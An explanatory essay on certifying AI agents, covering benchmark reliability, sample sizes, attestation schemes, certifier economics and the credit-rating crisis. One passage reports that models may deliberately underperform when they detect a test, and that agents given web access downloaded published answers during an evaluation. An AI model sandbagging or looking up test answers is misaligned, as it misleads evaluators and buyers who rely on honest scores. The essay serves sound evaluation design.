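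Suppose the average were 62%. At the prices used earlier, a provider whose agent succeeded 75% of the time could gain about 13 cents a task by proving it, and would do so if proof cost less than that. As providers of better agents published their results, the average in the next sample would fall, and the directory would lower the success rate it assigned to agents without published results. Buyers would not have to work out what silence implied, because the directory would give them the repeated feedback that made people more sceptical in the laboratory.

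But this works only if the program can distinguish evidence from assertion. If it accepted any number in the field, a provider with no tests could type in "95%" and do better than an honest competitor that left the field empty. The program would have to treat any success rate submitted without evidence the directory could check as silence too.

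## What a test can establish about an agent that keeps changing

Suppose the directory receives a laboratory's signed statement that version 3.2 of the contract agent summarised 182 of 200 leases correctly on 1 June. The laboratory has attached the leases and its marking, so the directory can check the claim. A buyer who reads the statement in November still needs to know what the laboratory tested and whether the agent now on offer is the same.

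### What the certificate describes

A certificate could describe the model alone, the model with its tools and instructions, or that whole system working on one buyer's documents. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) show how much this choice can matter. They gave Devstral-2, a coding model from Mistral, 500 real software faults to repair and ran the test ten times. The model averaged 63.5% in one scaffold (the software that supplies a model's instructions and tools) and 34.9% in another. A second model, DeepSWE-preview, scored 31.4% and 34.4% in the same two scaffolds. Devstral-2 therefore scored about twice as high as DeepSWE-preview in the first scaffold and about the same in the second.

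A newer model shows a similar gap. On *PolyWorkBench* (2026), a test of long tasks in several languages, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 92.3% in Claude Code and 69.8% in Codex.

Often, though, a new scaffold makes little difference. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ran seven models in three popular scaffolds and repeated runs to measure how much scores vary by chance. On their larger set of problems, they could rule out a difference of more than 5 points in eight of twelve comparisons. But one scaffold, OpenCode, trailed the other two by 8 to 9 points with one model and led one of them by 14 points with another. Scaffolds with similar accuracy can also differ in cost. Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, found up to a 40-fold difference in the number of tokens (the units of text by which model use is billed) per solved task.

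*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) estimated how well rankings from 22 benchmarks would hold up on similar tasks. On a scale from 0 to 1, rankings of complete systems scored 0.94 to 0.99, while rankings of the underlying models scored 0.15 to 0.84. Even unlimited similar tasks would raise the scores for models by only about 0.10, because the benchmarks cover so few scaffolds.

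A certificate should describe the complete system tested, including its model version, instructions, tools and time limits. No laboratory can test that system on every buyer's documents, so a buyer with a lot of work at stake should also run a short trial on its own contracts.

### How many tasks a test needs

The laboratory's score is 91%, but another 200 leases would probably have given a slightly different score. At 95% confidence, the result is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 86% to 94%. A trade body that requires 90% cannot tell from this test whether the agent qualifies. *AgentAssay* (2026), a method for retesting agents, returns "inconclusive" in such cases instead of a pass or a fail. Under its rule, an agent would need 48 correct results out of 50 to show that its success rate is at least 85%.

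An agent with a perfect test record may still fail sometimes. If it fails 1% of the time, it has just under a 5% chance of getting 300 independent tasks right in a row. At 95% confidence, then, 300 runs without a failure can't rule out a failure rate slightly below 1%. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* gives medical researchers a shortcut for estimating the highest rate that can't be ruled out, which is to divide 3 by the number of trials.

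| Failure rate to rule out, at 95% confidence | Runs needed with no failures | Runs needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

Small tests can look more precise than they are. The usual formula gives a margin of error of zero for an agent that gets 20 out of 20, yet an agent that fails 14% of the time would get a perfect score about once in every 20 times it took the test. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don’t Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, advise against using the formula for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. Many researchers report no uncertainty. According to *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, only 16% of 445 benchmark papers included any statistical test.

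Comparing two good agents takes more work. A laboratory needs roughly 430 tasks per agent to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between a 90% and a 95% success rate, with a 5% chance of reporting a difference when the agents are equally good. The same calculation applies to surgery, where *Outcome measurements in orthopedic* finds that a trial needs 433 patients per group to tell a 5% rate of repeat operations from a 10% rate. Similarly, Liu and Han's data show that a test with 445 problems could detect a 5-point difference 80% of the time, but one with 45 problems would miss a 12-point difference about half the time.

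The laboratory can use fewer tasks if it gives both agents the same ones, as *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends. Tasks that are hard for every agent then cannot count against only one. If the two agents' results had a correlation of 0.5, about 230 shared tasks would be enough, instead of 430.

### Why related tasks count for less

These numbers assume that the tasks are independent. If 40 of the 200 leases come from one landlord's template, an agent that misreads the template may get all 40 wrong, so testing all 40 reveals little more than testing one would. Miller calculated margins of error for three public tests and found that allowing for related questions made the margins between 1.1 and 3 times as wide. To make up for a margin three times as wide, a laboratory would need nine times as many questions.

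Results from repeated attempts at the same task are also correlated, with a correlation of 0.48 in a pilot for *ClawsBench* (2026). At that level, 300 attempts, five at each of 60 contracts, give about as much information as 103 independent runs. If the agent always gave the same result on the same contract, they would give only as much as 60, and a test with no failures would still allow a failure rate near 5%. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) points out that even knowing an agent's exact success rate on the test tasks leaves uncertainty about tasks outside the test.

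Tasks that share a source do not always produce similar results. *OpenGameEval* (2026) built 84 tasks on 11 shared game worlds, and accounting for the shared worlds widened the margins of error by only 6% on average. A laboratory should therefore measure and report the correlation between results on related tasks.

Testing an agent repeatedly on the same problems shows how consistent it is. In its better scaffold, Devstral-2 solved 63.5% of problems on an average attempt, 76.2% at least once in five attempts, and 49.1% on all five. A provider could truthfully advertise 76.2%, but a buyer who orders one summary usually gets one attempt.

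### Why a good score may not carry over

A large test can still measure the wrong thing. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) sets two conditions besides sample size: the test must resemble real use, and success must extend beyond the test items. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) derives statistical certificates for agents but warns that the certificates rest on assumptions that audits do not test.

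A test loses its value if the model has already seen the answers. *Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng et al., 2025) cites research in which GPT-4 correctly filled in hidden answers from a popular exam 57% of the time. That is well above chance and suggests that the exam had leaked into its training data. Agents can also look answers up during the test. When Liu and Han allowed web access in early runs, the DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the published repair in 71% of attempts. Liu and Han discarded those runs and cut off web access.

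The test's tasks may also differ from the buyer's work. Hardy and colleagues estimate that a ranking based on a single benchmark has a reliability of only 0.44 as a guide to performance across varied tasks. Spreading the same number of tasks over nine benchmarks raises this to 0.75. A law firm needs that breadth if it handles mergers, leases and employment contracts, but not if it handles only leases.

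Models can also behave differently if they detect a test. Kaur notes that some can deliberately underperform, and that asking more questions may add little if one strategy determines all the answers. For a commercial certificate, inflated results seem more likely. A provider that recognised the laboratory's requests could send them to a larger model than its customers get. Laboratories can make their requests harder to recognise by placing ordinary orders through accounts that hide who they are.

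### Changes after the test

An accurate certificate can become misleading when the agent changes. DeepSeek replaced its V4-Flash model with V4.1-Flash, and Liu and Han tested both on their 45 hardest problems. In the OpenCode scaffold, the old model solved 19 and the new one solved 27 in each of two runs. In the mini-SWE-agent scaffold, the old model solved 22, and the new one solved 21 in one run and 20 in the other. The update appears to have helped the OpenCode agent but not the mini-SWE-agent one, although 45 problems are too few to be sure.

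Scaffolds change much more often than models. Liu and Han cite research showing that popular ones get more than two new releases a day. The research also found that, with a fixed model, 35 consecutive releases of one scaffold did not significantly raise its score but nearly doubled the number of tokens it used. Most releases may therefore leave accuracy unchanged. If every release cancelled a scaffold's certificate, the certificate would often last less than a day.

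### Opinions, test records and proofs of execution

A lawyer who reads 30 of the agent's summaries can judge qualities that no answer key covers, such as whether a client would misunderstand them. The lawyer's opinion supports a claim about those 30 summaries, but the buyer has to trust the lawyer's skill and honesty. A second lawyer could mark the same summaries independently, which would at least show how much the verdict depends on the lawyer.

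For a test to be reproducible, its record should contain the tasks, the marking rules, every output, the number of attempts, and the exact versions and settings. It also needs the code that connects the agent to the test. In a study that Liu and Han cite, one scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal connection and 73.4% with a complete one.

Rerunning the test is unlikely to produce exactly the same score. Bjarnason and colleagues ran the same 500 problems ten times under identical conditions and found gaps of 2.2 to 6 points between the best and worst scores. Scores varied even at the model setting meant to remove randomness. A rerun that gave the contract agent 89% would therefore not discredit the laboratory's 91%.

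Cryptography can show where a record came from. *AgentDID* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a signed credential that an agent can present to anyone who wants to hire it. Before signing, an outside issuer runs a standard benchmark and tries the agent's tools. The issuer also looks for a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern in the agent's text, to confirm which model wrote it. The credential contains the benchmark's name and version, the score, a link to the full report, and a digital fingerprint of the test data.

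The hiring agent checks the signature and expiry date, then gives the other agent a small live task, such as summarising a passage and looking up the date. The exchange took about 13.5 seconds in Xu and colleagues' trials. They estimate that registering an identity costs $0.88.

As with a signed agent card, the signature proves where the score came from but doesn't prove that the score is right. The live task shows that the agent is running and can use its tools, but an agent that misreads indemnification clauses could easily pass it. The design also assumes that the issuer is honest and competent, so a careless issuer's score would pass every check. Because the issuer checks the watermark only before signing, a provider could later switch to a cheaper model.

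*TessIndex* (Goenka, Pathak and Asthana, 2026) proposes running the test inside secure hardware, which isolates a program and can sign a statement of which code it ran. The agent performs a dummy task there, several verifiers compare the result with conditions set in advance, and a blockchain stores their verdict. This could prove that particular code produced a particular result. But the verifiers all check the same single run, and even a weak agent will often pass once. If the agent calls a model on another company's servers, the proof does not cover that model unless those servers supply their own proof. TessIndex has no measured results yet, and the paper leaves its resistance to fake capability claims and expired attestations to future work.

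Hardware proof may be most useful for connecting a test record to the agent a buyer is about to hire. Aaraj (2026), a commentary in *Technology Innovation Institute* by the institute's head, argues that such proof can show which version of an agent ran and with what tools and data. If that version matches the one in the laboratory's record, the buyer knows that the result of 182 out of 200 applies to the software now on offer. The buyer needs both the proof and the record, because the proof does not measure accuracy and the record could describe software that the provider no longer runs.

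### Public tests and secret tests

Anyone can rerun a public test, but a provider can also train its agent on the test or adjust the agent's instructions until the score rises. Secret questions make this much harder, but buyers must then trust the tester to choose fair questions, keep them secret and mark the answers correctly.

Wohnig and colleagues propose a compromise called PeerBench. The testers publish a digital fingerprint of the questions and answers in advance. After the test, they reveal a random selection so that others can check it against the fingerprint and look for errors. They regularly replace old questions with new ones and never use a revealed question for a new score.

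The fingerprint prevents testers from changing the questions after seeing the results, but they can write questions that suit a favoured provider or leak the questions beforehand, so a certifier's motives still matter. Buyers also have to trust the score until the testers reveal some questions.

Cryptography might eventually let a tester prove a score without revealing the questions. CCTI, a research centre announced in November 2026 with a £2.4 million British government grant, is working on proofs about confidential records. Its main example concerns a supplier's production and finances, which may be easier to document than the quality of an agent's legal summaries.

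### When to retest, and what it costs

A certificate should expire on a fixed date even if the provider changes nothing, because test questions leak and buyers' work changes. It should also end as soon as the provider changes the model, since the old model's score is a poor guide to how the new model will perform. After smaller changes to the instructions or tools, a short check could keep the certificate valid.

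The 20-task trial described earlier, with a pass mark of 16, would detect about 98% of switches from an agent that completes 92% of tasks to one that completes 55%. A laboratory that ran it every week with fresh tasks would use 1,040 tasks a year and get about one false alarm, which it could check with a full test. But the weekly trial would usually miss a fall from 95% to 90%, so the laboratory would still need occasional tests with hundreds of tasks.

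Suppose, as before, that a full test costs $2,000 and the agent handles 20,000 tasks a year. One test a year costs 10 cents a task, and four cost 40 cents. In Mittal's example, proof of quality is worth 18.5 cents a task to a good provider if buyers think other agents are average, and 37 cents if they think the others are weak. An annual test therefore pays for itself in both cases. Quarterly tests do so only if the agent handles at least 43,000 tasks a year in the first case, or 22,000 in the second. If there are two releases a day, testing every one would cost nearly $1.5 million a year.

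Laboratories can reduce these costs by testing in stages. *CORE-RL* (2026) calculates that 45 runs without a failure can show a failure rate below 5% at 90% confidence, but that 77 runs are needed if one fails. It recommends adding runs only while the agent could still qualify. The laboratory must fix the stopping rule in advance, because checking the results repeatedly gives a weak agent extra chances to pass. Hardy and colleagues estimate that a better choice of tasks and benchmarks could cut the cost of ranking models by up to 83%.

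Even one full test a year may cost a small provider more than the proof is worth, but the provider could still offer each large customer a short trial on the customer's own contracts.

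## How much a certifier chooses to reveal

A laboratory that has tested an agent properly still has to decide what to publish. Suppose a laboratory sells a "Certified Coding Agent" badge and never lies about its results, but wants to maximize its profit. Agents' success rates are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, and each provider knows its own agent's rate. Buyers pay 1 cent a task for each percentage point of success they expect. Without the laboratory, they cannot tell the agents apart, so they expect the average rate of 50% and pay 50 cents a task for any agent.

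### A badge that almost every agent can get

*Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries* (Lizzeri, 1999) shows that a certifier with no competitors can maximize its profit by revealing only whether quality exceeds some minimal standard. Suppose the laboratory refuses its badge only to agents that succeed on less than 1% of tasks. Buyers then expect a success rate of 50.5% from an agent with the badge and 0.5% from one without it. A provider will therefore pay up to 50 cents a task for the badge, and 99% of providers buy it.

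| What the laboratory publishes | Highest-earning flat fee per task | Providers that pay | Average income per provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Badge with a pass mark of 1% | 50 cents | 99% | 49.5 cents |
| Badge with a pass mark of 50% | 50 cents | 50% | 25 cents |
| Badge with a pass mark of 90% | 50 cents | 10% | 5 cents |
| Exact scores | 25 cents | 50% | 12.5 cents |

Raising the pass mark does not let the laboratory charge more, because the average quality of agents with and without the badge rises by the same amount and the gap stays at 50 points. It also means fewer providers pay. The laboratory earns less from reporting exact scores than from awarding a badge, because a weak agent gains nothing from a low score and the laboratory has to cut its fee to attract more than the very best agents.

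The laboratory could even skip the test. If buyers presume the worst of any agent without a badge, as they do in unraveling, every provider will pay almost 50 cents for a badge that shows only that it paid. Buyers learn nothing new, and the laboratory keeps nearly all of what providers used to earn. Providers would be better off if the badge did not exist, but a provider would do even worse as the only one without it.

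This depends on buyers already expecting the badge. If no agent had a badge, an agent without one would be average and earn 50 cents, so no provider would pay much to join a scheme with almost no standard. A new laboratory could have trouble getting started unless a large directory began to hide agents without the badge.

### When the laboratory gains by revealing more

Lizzeri's certifier charges every seller the same fee. Stahl and Strausz (2017), in *Certification and Market Transparency*, show that if the fee can depend on the result, revealing everything is at least as profitable as revealing less. The laboratory could charge 89 cents for a score of 90% and 49 cents for a score of 50%. It would still collect almost everything that providers earn, and buyers would know each agent's success rate. The model assumes that the certifier is honest, but charging more for higher scores would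 give the laboratory a reason to inflate them.

In Lizzeri's model, every product sells whatever buyers learn about it, so information also changes only who gets the money. Quesada and Peyrache, in *Monopoly intermediary and information transmission*, find that the certifier discloses nothing when buyers are risk neutral, meaning that they care only about average quality. In that case the certifier cannot increase the total gains from trade. If a company would pay extra to avoid an unreliable coding agent, the certifier can also sell information that reduces that risk.

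Buyers can also use information to decide how much work to give an agent. *Informative Certification* (Celik and Strausz, 2026) gives an example in which a product is either good or bad, and the seller has only a private estimate of the chance that it is good. Buyers order more when that chance is higher. A certifier earns an average of 0.25 per seller if it sells an empty certificate at one price, and 0.33 if it sells the same certificate at many prices, because each seller's choice of price reveals its estimate and buyers adjust their orders.

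Testing every product would raise the total gains to 0.5. Testing costs the certifier nothing, but in this example it earns most by testing nothing. Sellers with high estimates expect to do well on a real test. If the certifier offered real tests to weaker sellers at a price they would accept, the stronger sellers would want the same deal, and the certifier would have to charge them less. In other versions of the model, the certifier does some testing, but less than would be best for everyone combined. A laboratory that certifies coding agents in this position would reveal what providers already knew about their agents but leave some of what they didn't know unmeasured, such as how an agent handles an unfamiliar programming language.

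A third assumption is that quality is fixed. Suppose instead that every agent starts at 55% and its provider can buy Mittal's 10-cent improvement to 92%. A badge that anyone can buy is then worthless, because agents with and without it are equally weak. A badge that requires 92% is worth up to 27 cents a task after the cost of the improvement, so the laboratory profits from setting a real standard. Albano and Lizzeri (2001), in *Strategic Certification and Provision of Quality*, find that a certifier leads sellers to offer better quality, though not as good as they would offer if buyers could see quality for themselves.

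### What competition changes

Suppose a rival laboratory offers exact scores for 20 cents a task. The provider of a 90% agent, who keeps half a cent after paying for the first laboratory's badge, would keep 70 cents by switching. Nearly every provider whose agent succeeds on more than about 20% of tasks would also gain by switching. The agents that kept the old badge would average only about 10%, so no provider would pay 50 cents for it. The first laboratory would have to publish scores as well, and the two would then compete on price.

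Lizzeri claims only that competition *can* lead to full disclosure. In *Competition in Certification Markets* (Fazeli, 2019), certifiers compete on both fees and standards, and one sets a high standard while the other sets a minimal one. A buyer of coding agents could then learn something from which badge an agent had, but still would not know its score.

### Why certificates are often pass or fail

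Many certifiers that publish only a pass are not trying to maximise profit. *Coarse Grades* (Harbaugh and Rasmusen, 2018) cites a count in which nonprofits controlled 209 of 363 environmental labelling schemes. It shows that even a certifier that aims only to inform the public may inform it better by withholding exact scores, because more sellers will then apply.

Suppose a $2,000 test covers 5,000 tasks, so certification costs each provider 40 cents a task. If the laboratory publishes exact scores, only agents above 80% apply. With a pass mark of 50%, every agent above 50% applies, because passing raises an agent's price from 25 to 75 cents. Buyers' estimates are more accurate with the pass mark than with exact scores, and more accurate still with a mixed scheme that gives a plain pass to agents between 40% and 80% and publishes exact scores above that. Harbaugh and Rasmusen judge each scheme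 by the average squared error in buyers' estimates, and the table gives its square root.

| What the laboratory publishes | Agents that apply | Buyers' typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | None | 29 points |
| Exact scores | Above 80% | 21 points |
| Pass or fail, with a pass mark of 50% | Above 50% | 14 points |
| Pass from 40%, exact score from 80% | Above 40% | 10 points |

In this example, pass/fail certification beats exact scores only when certification costs more than about 31 cents a task. At 10 cents, exact scores would attract every agent above 20% and leave a typical error of less than 3 points, compared with 14 points for a pass mark of 50%. If most sellers are good, however, exact scoring can attract nobody at costs where pass/fail still works, because buyers already think well of sellers without a certificate.

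Harbaugh and Rasmusen found grading data for 174 voluntary environmental labels in OECD countries. Only five of these gave exact grades or more than a few levels, compared with all five compulsory labels. Five compulsory labels is a small sample, but the difference is what we would expect if certifiers simplify their grades to attract applicants. The FTC considered replacing the exact figures on its compulsory energy label with stars, but kept the figures after finding that consumers learned most from them.

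A directory that tests coding agents without asking their providers therefore has little reason to hide the scores. A laboratory that needs providers to apply may have a good reason to hide them, but buyers have to know the pass mark. If the mark is 50%, certified agents succeed 75% of the time on average, and only two in five reach 80%. Without a stated standard, "certified" might mean only that the provider paid.

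### Strict and lenient certifiers

Sellers can often choose among several certifiers. *A Model of Forum Shopping* (Lerner and Tirole, 2006) studies how the owner of a product or idea chooses a certifier to persuade others to adopt it. It finds that owners with more attractive offerings choose friendlier certifiers and make fewer concessions to users.

Suppose buyers will use a coding agent only if they expect it to succeed at least 70% of the time. Two providers, a well-known company and a newcomer, have to choose a laboratory before they know how good their agents are. Buyers believe the well-known company's agent could have a success rate anywhere from 55% to 95%, and the newcomer's anywhere from 40% to 80%. One laboratory has a pass mark of 50% and the other 60%.

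The company chooses the lenient laboratory because its agent is certain to pass there, and buyers will then expect 75%, which is enough for them to use it. If the newcomer's agent passed the same test, buyers would expect only 65% and refuse to use it, so the newcomer has to choose the strict laboratory. Its agent has an even chance of passing there, and buyers will expect 70% if it does. A buyer who assumed that the stricter badge meant a better agent would choose the newcomer's agent, which is weaker on average.

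A provider's choice of certifier reveals more when the provider knows how good its agent is. Harbaugh and Rasmusen note that with enough pass/fail certifiers of differing strictness, each seller takes the hardest test it can pass, so buyers can infer its exact quality. For coding agents, buyers, or the models choosing for them, would have to know how dozens of badges ranked.

### Failed applications

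Most certifiers that sellers choose do not reveal which applicants they rejected. *Fear of Rejection?* (Farhi, Lerner and Tirole, 2013) examines what would change if certifiers had to reveal this. In the paper's model, sellers do not know their own quality, and a seller rejected by a strict certifier can try a lenient one later.

Suppose half of all coding agents succeed on 90% of tasks and the other half on 60%. The strict laboratory passes only the 90% agents, while the lenient one passes both kinds and rejects only a few very weak agents, which this example ignores. If a provider applies to the strict laboratory first and its agent fails, the delay in selling the agent costs the provider 5% of its income.

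If every provider goes straight to the lenient laboratory, each earns 75 cents a task. But a provider that secretly tries the strict one first can expect 80.6 cents, because it earns 90 cents if it passes and 75 cents less the 5% if it fails. Every provider therefore tries the strict laboratory first. Buyers work out that any agent with the lenient badge has already failed the strict test, so they pay only 60 cents for it. Providers now average 73.5 cents, less than the 75 cents they would have earned if none had tried the strict laboratory.

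If the strict laboratory has to publish its rejections, buyers will pay 60 cents for an agent they know has failed, but 75 cents for one that went straight to the lenient laboratory. Trying the strict test first yields 73.5 cents on average, so providers stop doing it. They each gain 1.5 cents, but buyers can no longer tell the 90% agents from the 60% ones. Farhi and colleagues conclude that compulsory transparency never hurts sellers and may help them, while it may help or hurt buyers. The case for compulsory transparency is stronger if buyers don't realise that an agent with a lenient badge may have failed elsewhere.

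The case for publishing every score is also stronger when tests make mistakes. Farhi and colleagues assume that the same kind of test always gives the same result, so nobody takes it twice. Scores on coding tests vary more by chance. Suppose an agent succeeds on 80% of tasks and needs at least 18 out of 20 to pass. It has a 21% chance of passing on one attempt, and a 68% chance of passing at least once in five attempts on fresh tasks. If the laboratory publishes only the pass, a buyer may think the agent reached 90%, but if it publishes all five scores, the buyer can add them up and will probably get a total near 80 out of 100.

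The laboratory would have to register each attempt before the attempt began, and treat a renamed copy of an agent as the same agent. It would also have to resist pressure from providers, its customers, who each prefer a laboratory that keeps failures secret. A strict certifier with market power has another reason to hide its rejections, because doing so makes buyers suspicious of its lenient rivals. Competition can remove the problem in Lizzeri's model, but it does not do so here.

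Farhi and colleagues attribute the secrecy to sellers choosing the certifier, rather than to sellers paying it. American colleges, rather than applicants, chose which admissions tests to use, and they historically received scores from every attempt. In 2009 the College Board began letting students send only some of their SAT scores. Critics asked whether it was trying to keep up with the rival ACT, which already allowed this.

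### Who should pay an honest certifier

Stahl and Strausz show that if the certifier is honest, certification can be more informative when sellers pay for it than when buyers do, even though buyers need the information. Sellers use certification to prove that they are good, and buyers use it to check sellers they doubt.

Suppose 40% of coding agents are careful and do work worth $100 a job, but cost $55 a job to run. The rest are careless, do work worth $20 a job and cost almost nothing to run. If buyers cannot tell them apart, they will pay at most the average value of $52 a job. This is less than the careful agents cost to run, so those agents leave the market.

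If providers pay, the laboratory can charge up to $45 for a test that costs it nothing to run. Every careful provider pays, and careless providers don't, because their agents would fail. Buyers then know the quality of every agent, including those without a badge. The laboratory cannot profit here from a badge that anyone can buy, because careful providers would leave the market if buyers still paid an average price.

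If buyers pay for testing instead, careful providers ask $60 a job, and careless ones ask the same price two thirds of the time. A buyer who sees a price of $60 therefore has an even chance of dealing with a careful provider. The laboratory charges $20 for a test, and buyers order one two thirds of the time. Otherwise they hire the agent without knowing whether it is careful. In about 27% of cases, a test shows that the agent is careless and no sale takes place, although its work would have been worth $20 to the buyer.

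A missing badge counts against a provider when providers pay, because a good one would have bought it, but when buyers pay, a missing test means only that nobody ordered one. The laboratory also has a reason to keep buyers uncertain, since they will pay most for a test when a provider is equally likely to be good or bad. It chooses the $20 price because that price produces those odds. Even so, it would earn only about $11 per provider on average, compared with $18 if providers paid.

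Stahl and Strausz report that suppliers, not carmakers, request about 80% of the tests on car modules. This fits their model, although other explanations are possible. The model's ranking of seller payment over buyer payment can reverse if a subsidy lets buyers order tests well below cost. Buyers then need to check only some of the agents to keep careless providers honest, whereas under seller payment the laboratory tests every careful agent. Stahl and Strausz see this as a reason for subsidised consumer organisations to sell their test results to buyers.

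The advantage of seller payment is smaller if many providers have never measured their agents, because a missing badge is then weaker evidence of poor quality. Stahl and Strausz also leave bribery and bias out of their model. They point out that a buyer could also have reason to bribe a certifier, since a poor result might lower the price. In their view, switching from seller to buyer payment is justified only if capture is significantly worse when sellers pay.

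## How certifiers are captured: the credit rating agencies

A certifier is captured when it persistently favours the interests of those it grades, whether through money, access, staff or rules. Stahl and Strausz leave capture out of their model. The best-documented example is the credit rating agencies, which gave their top rating to thousands of American mortgage securities that later collapsed.

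A wrong grade can have causes other than capture. Suppose a laboratory reports that the contract agent summarises 95% of leases correctly when the true figure is 88%. It may have drawn an unusually easy sample by chance, but over many tests such honest errors will be too low about as often as too high. Or it may have used a poor method, such as testing only short leases, which would raise every agent's score regardless of who pays. A laboratory that publishes only a pass gives a coarse grade, but a true one. A laboratory that invents its results is committing fraud. A captured laboratory may do none of these things, but its markers give the customer the benefit of the doubt whenever they are unsure whether a summary is correct, and they may sincerely believe the result.

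It takes many grades to tell which of these happened. If a certifier has been captured, its errors tend to favour its customers and to be larger where it has more to gain.

### How issuers came to pay

A credit rating grades how likely a borrower is to repay, from AAA at the top to D for a borrower that has defaulted. John Moody published the first ratings, of railroad bonds, in 1909. He and later competitors sold their ratings to investors (Competition Policy International). No rule required anyone to use the ratings, which mostly reflected public information. Even so, Bernstein, Frydman and Hilt found in *The Value of Ratings* (2023) that when Moody graded a bond lower than its market price implied, investors began to demand a higher return on it.

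In the early 1970s the agencies began to charge issuers, the companies and public bodies that borrow by selling bonds. Cheap photocopying was spreading, which made it hard to stop investors from sharing ratings that only one of them had paid for. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, report that by 2008 Standard & Poor's (S&P) was charging up to 0.0425% of the value of most corporate issues, with a minimum of $67,500. A $500 million bond could bring in up to $212,500.

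Meanwhile, regulators were making investors more dependent on ratings. In 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, created a category of officially recognised rating agencies. Banks and insurers had to hold more capital against bonds with low ratings, and many funds could not buy such bonds at all. A 1991 rule restricted money market funds to securities with one of the two highest grades from at least two recognised agencies. Some investors therefore needed securities with high grades, whether or not they believed the grades were accurate.

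### AAA mortgage securities

To make a mortgage-backed security, a bank pools thousands of home loans and sells the right to the repayments in slices called tranches. The lowest tranche takes the first losses, so the highest can look very safe even if many of the loans are bad. A collateralised debt obligation (CDO) does the same with a pool of other debts, often including tranches of mortgage securities. According to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *Credit Ratings and the Financial Crisis* (2010), Moody's alone rated $4.7 trillion of home-mortgage securities and $736 billion of CDOs between 2000 and 2007.

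The bankers who assembled a CDO could redesign it until it got the grade they wanted. They had free access to the agencies' software, so they often knew the likely result before they asked for a rating. The sale usually depended on each tranche getting a minimum grade. If the bankers could not agree with an agency, they could pay a small fee to end the contract and try another. Tom McGuire, a former Moody's executive, said, "The banks pay only if [the rating agency] delivers the desired rating."

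The three largest agencies' combined revenue rose from less than $3 billion in 2002 to over $6 billion in 2007, mostly from rating complex financial products, according to Senator Carl Levin's opening statement at a 2010 hearing of the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee.

In July 2007, Moody's and S&P began to downgrade mortgage securities by the hundreds, then the thousands. On one day in January 2008, S&P downgraded or issued warnings on more than 6,300 mortgage securities and 1,900 CDOs. *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, a 2011 report by the Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, found that the two agencies eventually cut the vast majority of their AAA ratings on these securities to junk, the range below BBB that many investors are not allowed to hold.

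### Today's fee against tomorrow's reputation

The agencies said that they would never inflate a grade because their business depended on their reputation. Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet (2009), in *Rating the raters*, built a model to examine that defence. In its simplest form, a rater gains by inflating a grade when

extra fee today > chance of exposure × present value of the business it would then lose

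Suppose a laboratory earns $1 million a year and values income a year from now at 90% of income today. Its future business is worth $9 million. A large provider offers it an extra $200,000 of work in return for lenient marking. If there is a 4% chance that buyers will find out and all stop using the laboratory, the expected loss is $360,000, and the laboratory should refuse. But if buyers would take ten years to find out, that loss is worth only about $126,000 today, and the laboratory gains by accepting.

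Mathis and colleagues conclude that reputation keeps a rater honest only if enough of its income comes from sources other than complex products. A rater caught lying could lose that other income, and lying does nothing to increase it. When complex products bring in most of its income, the rater is sometimes too lenient, and once its reputation is good enough, it always inflates its ratings.

*Credit Rating and Competition* (Camanho, Deb and Liu, 2010) uses a belief-updating rule that helps explain why a good reputation makes a rater less honest. Suppose that half of all agents are good and fail on an important job 10% of the time, while bad agents always fail. Buyers think that a dishonest laboratory would certify one bad agent in five, and that an honest one would certify none. If they are 95% sure that a laboratory is honest, they will still be 86% sure after one of its certified agents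 fails, because they mostly put the failure down to bad luck. If they are only 50% sure, one failure reduces their confidence to 25%. A trusted laboratory can therefore survive a few inflated certificates that would ruin one that buyers already doubted.

### Shopping among honest raters

Published ratings can be too high even if every rater is honest. *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity* (Skreta and Veldkamp, 2009) models issuers that collect several ratings and disclose only the most favourable. Each rating is right on average, but this selection biases the published ratings upward.

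When an issuer publishes the higher of two independent, equally noisy ratings, that rating exceeds their average by half the gap between them. If the errors follow a normal curve, the average gap is 1.13 standard deviations, so the published rating is on average about 0.56 standard deviations too high.

If an agent summarises 85% of leases correctly, its score on a test of 20 leases has a standard deviation of about 8 percentage points. A provider that hired two laboratories and published the better score would overstate the agent's success rate by about 4.5 points on average. With five laboratories, the overstatement would be about 9 points. If two laboratories each tested the agent on 200 leases, the overstatement would be only 1.4 points, so providers gain less from shopping among laboratories when the tests are larger.

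Skreta and Veldkamp explain why having issuers pay for ratings seemed to work for decades before it failed. Raters tend to agree about a simple bond, so an issuer gains little by asking several of them. In a separate summary, Skreta and Veldkamp write that the system failed when products became more complex, which made honest ratings differ more.

During the mortgage boom, investors could not correct for rating shopping because they did not know how many ratings an issuer had sought. Brian Clarkson, then president of Moody's Investors Service, acknowledged, "There is a lot of rating shopping that goes on," and said the market could not tell which agencies had seen a deal without being hired to rate it.

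### Why a rival can make grades less reliable

In Lizzeri's model, competition can push certifiers to reveal more, but they cannot lie. *The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010) models agencies that can inflate their ratings and issuers that can buy only the ratings they like. A second agency could give investors more information, but it also gives issuers another chance to shop for a good rating. Under a broad range of conditions in this model, the market works better with one agency than with two.

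This result depends on some investors taking ratings at face value. Bolton and colleagues suggest these might be fund managers whose pay hardly depends on how their investments turn out. If every investor understood the agencies' incentives, inflated ratings would fool nobody, and the agencies would gain much less from issuing them. Bolton and colleagues expect agencies to inflate ratings more during booms, when more investors are trusting and fewer bad products fail.

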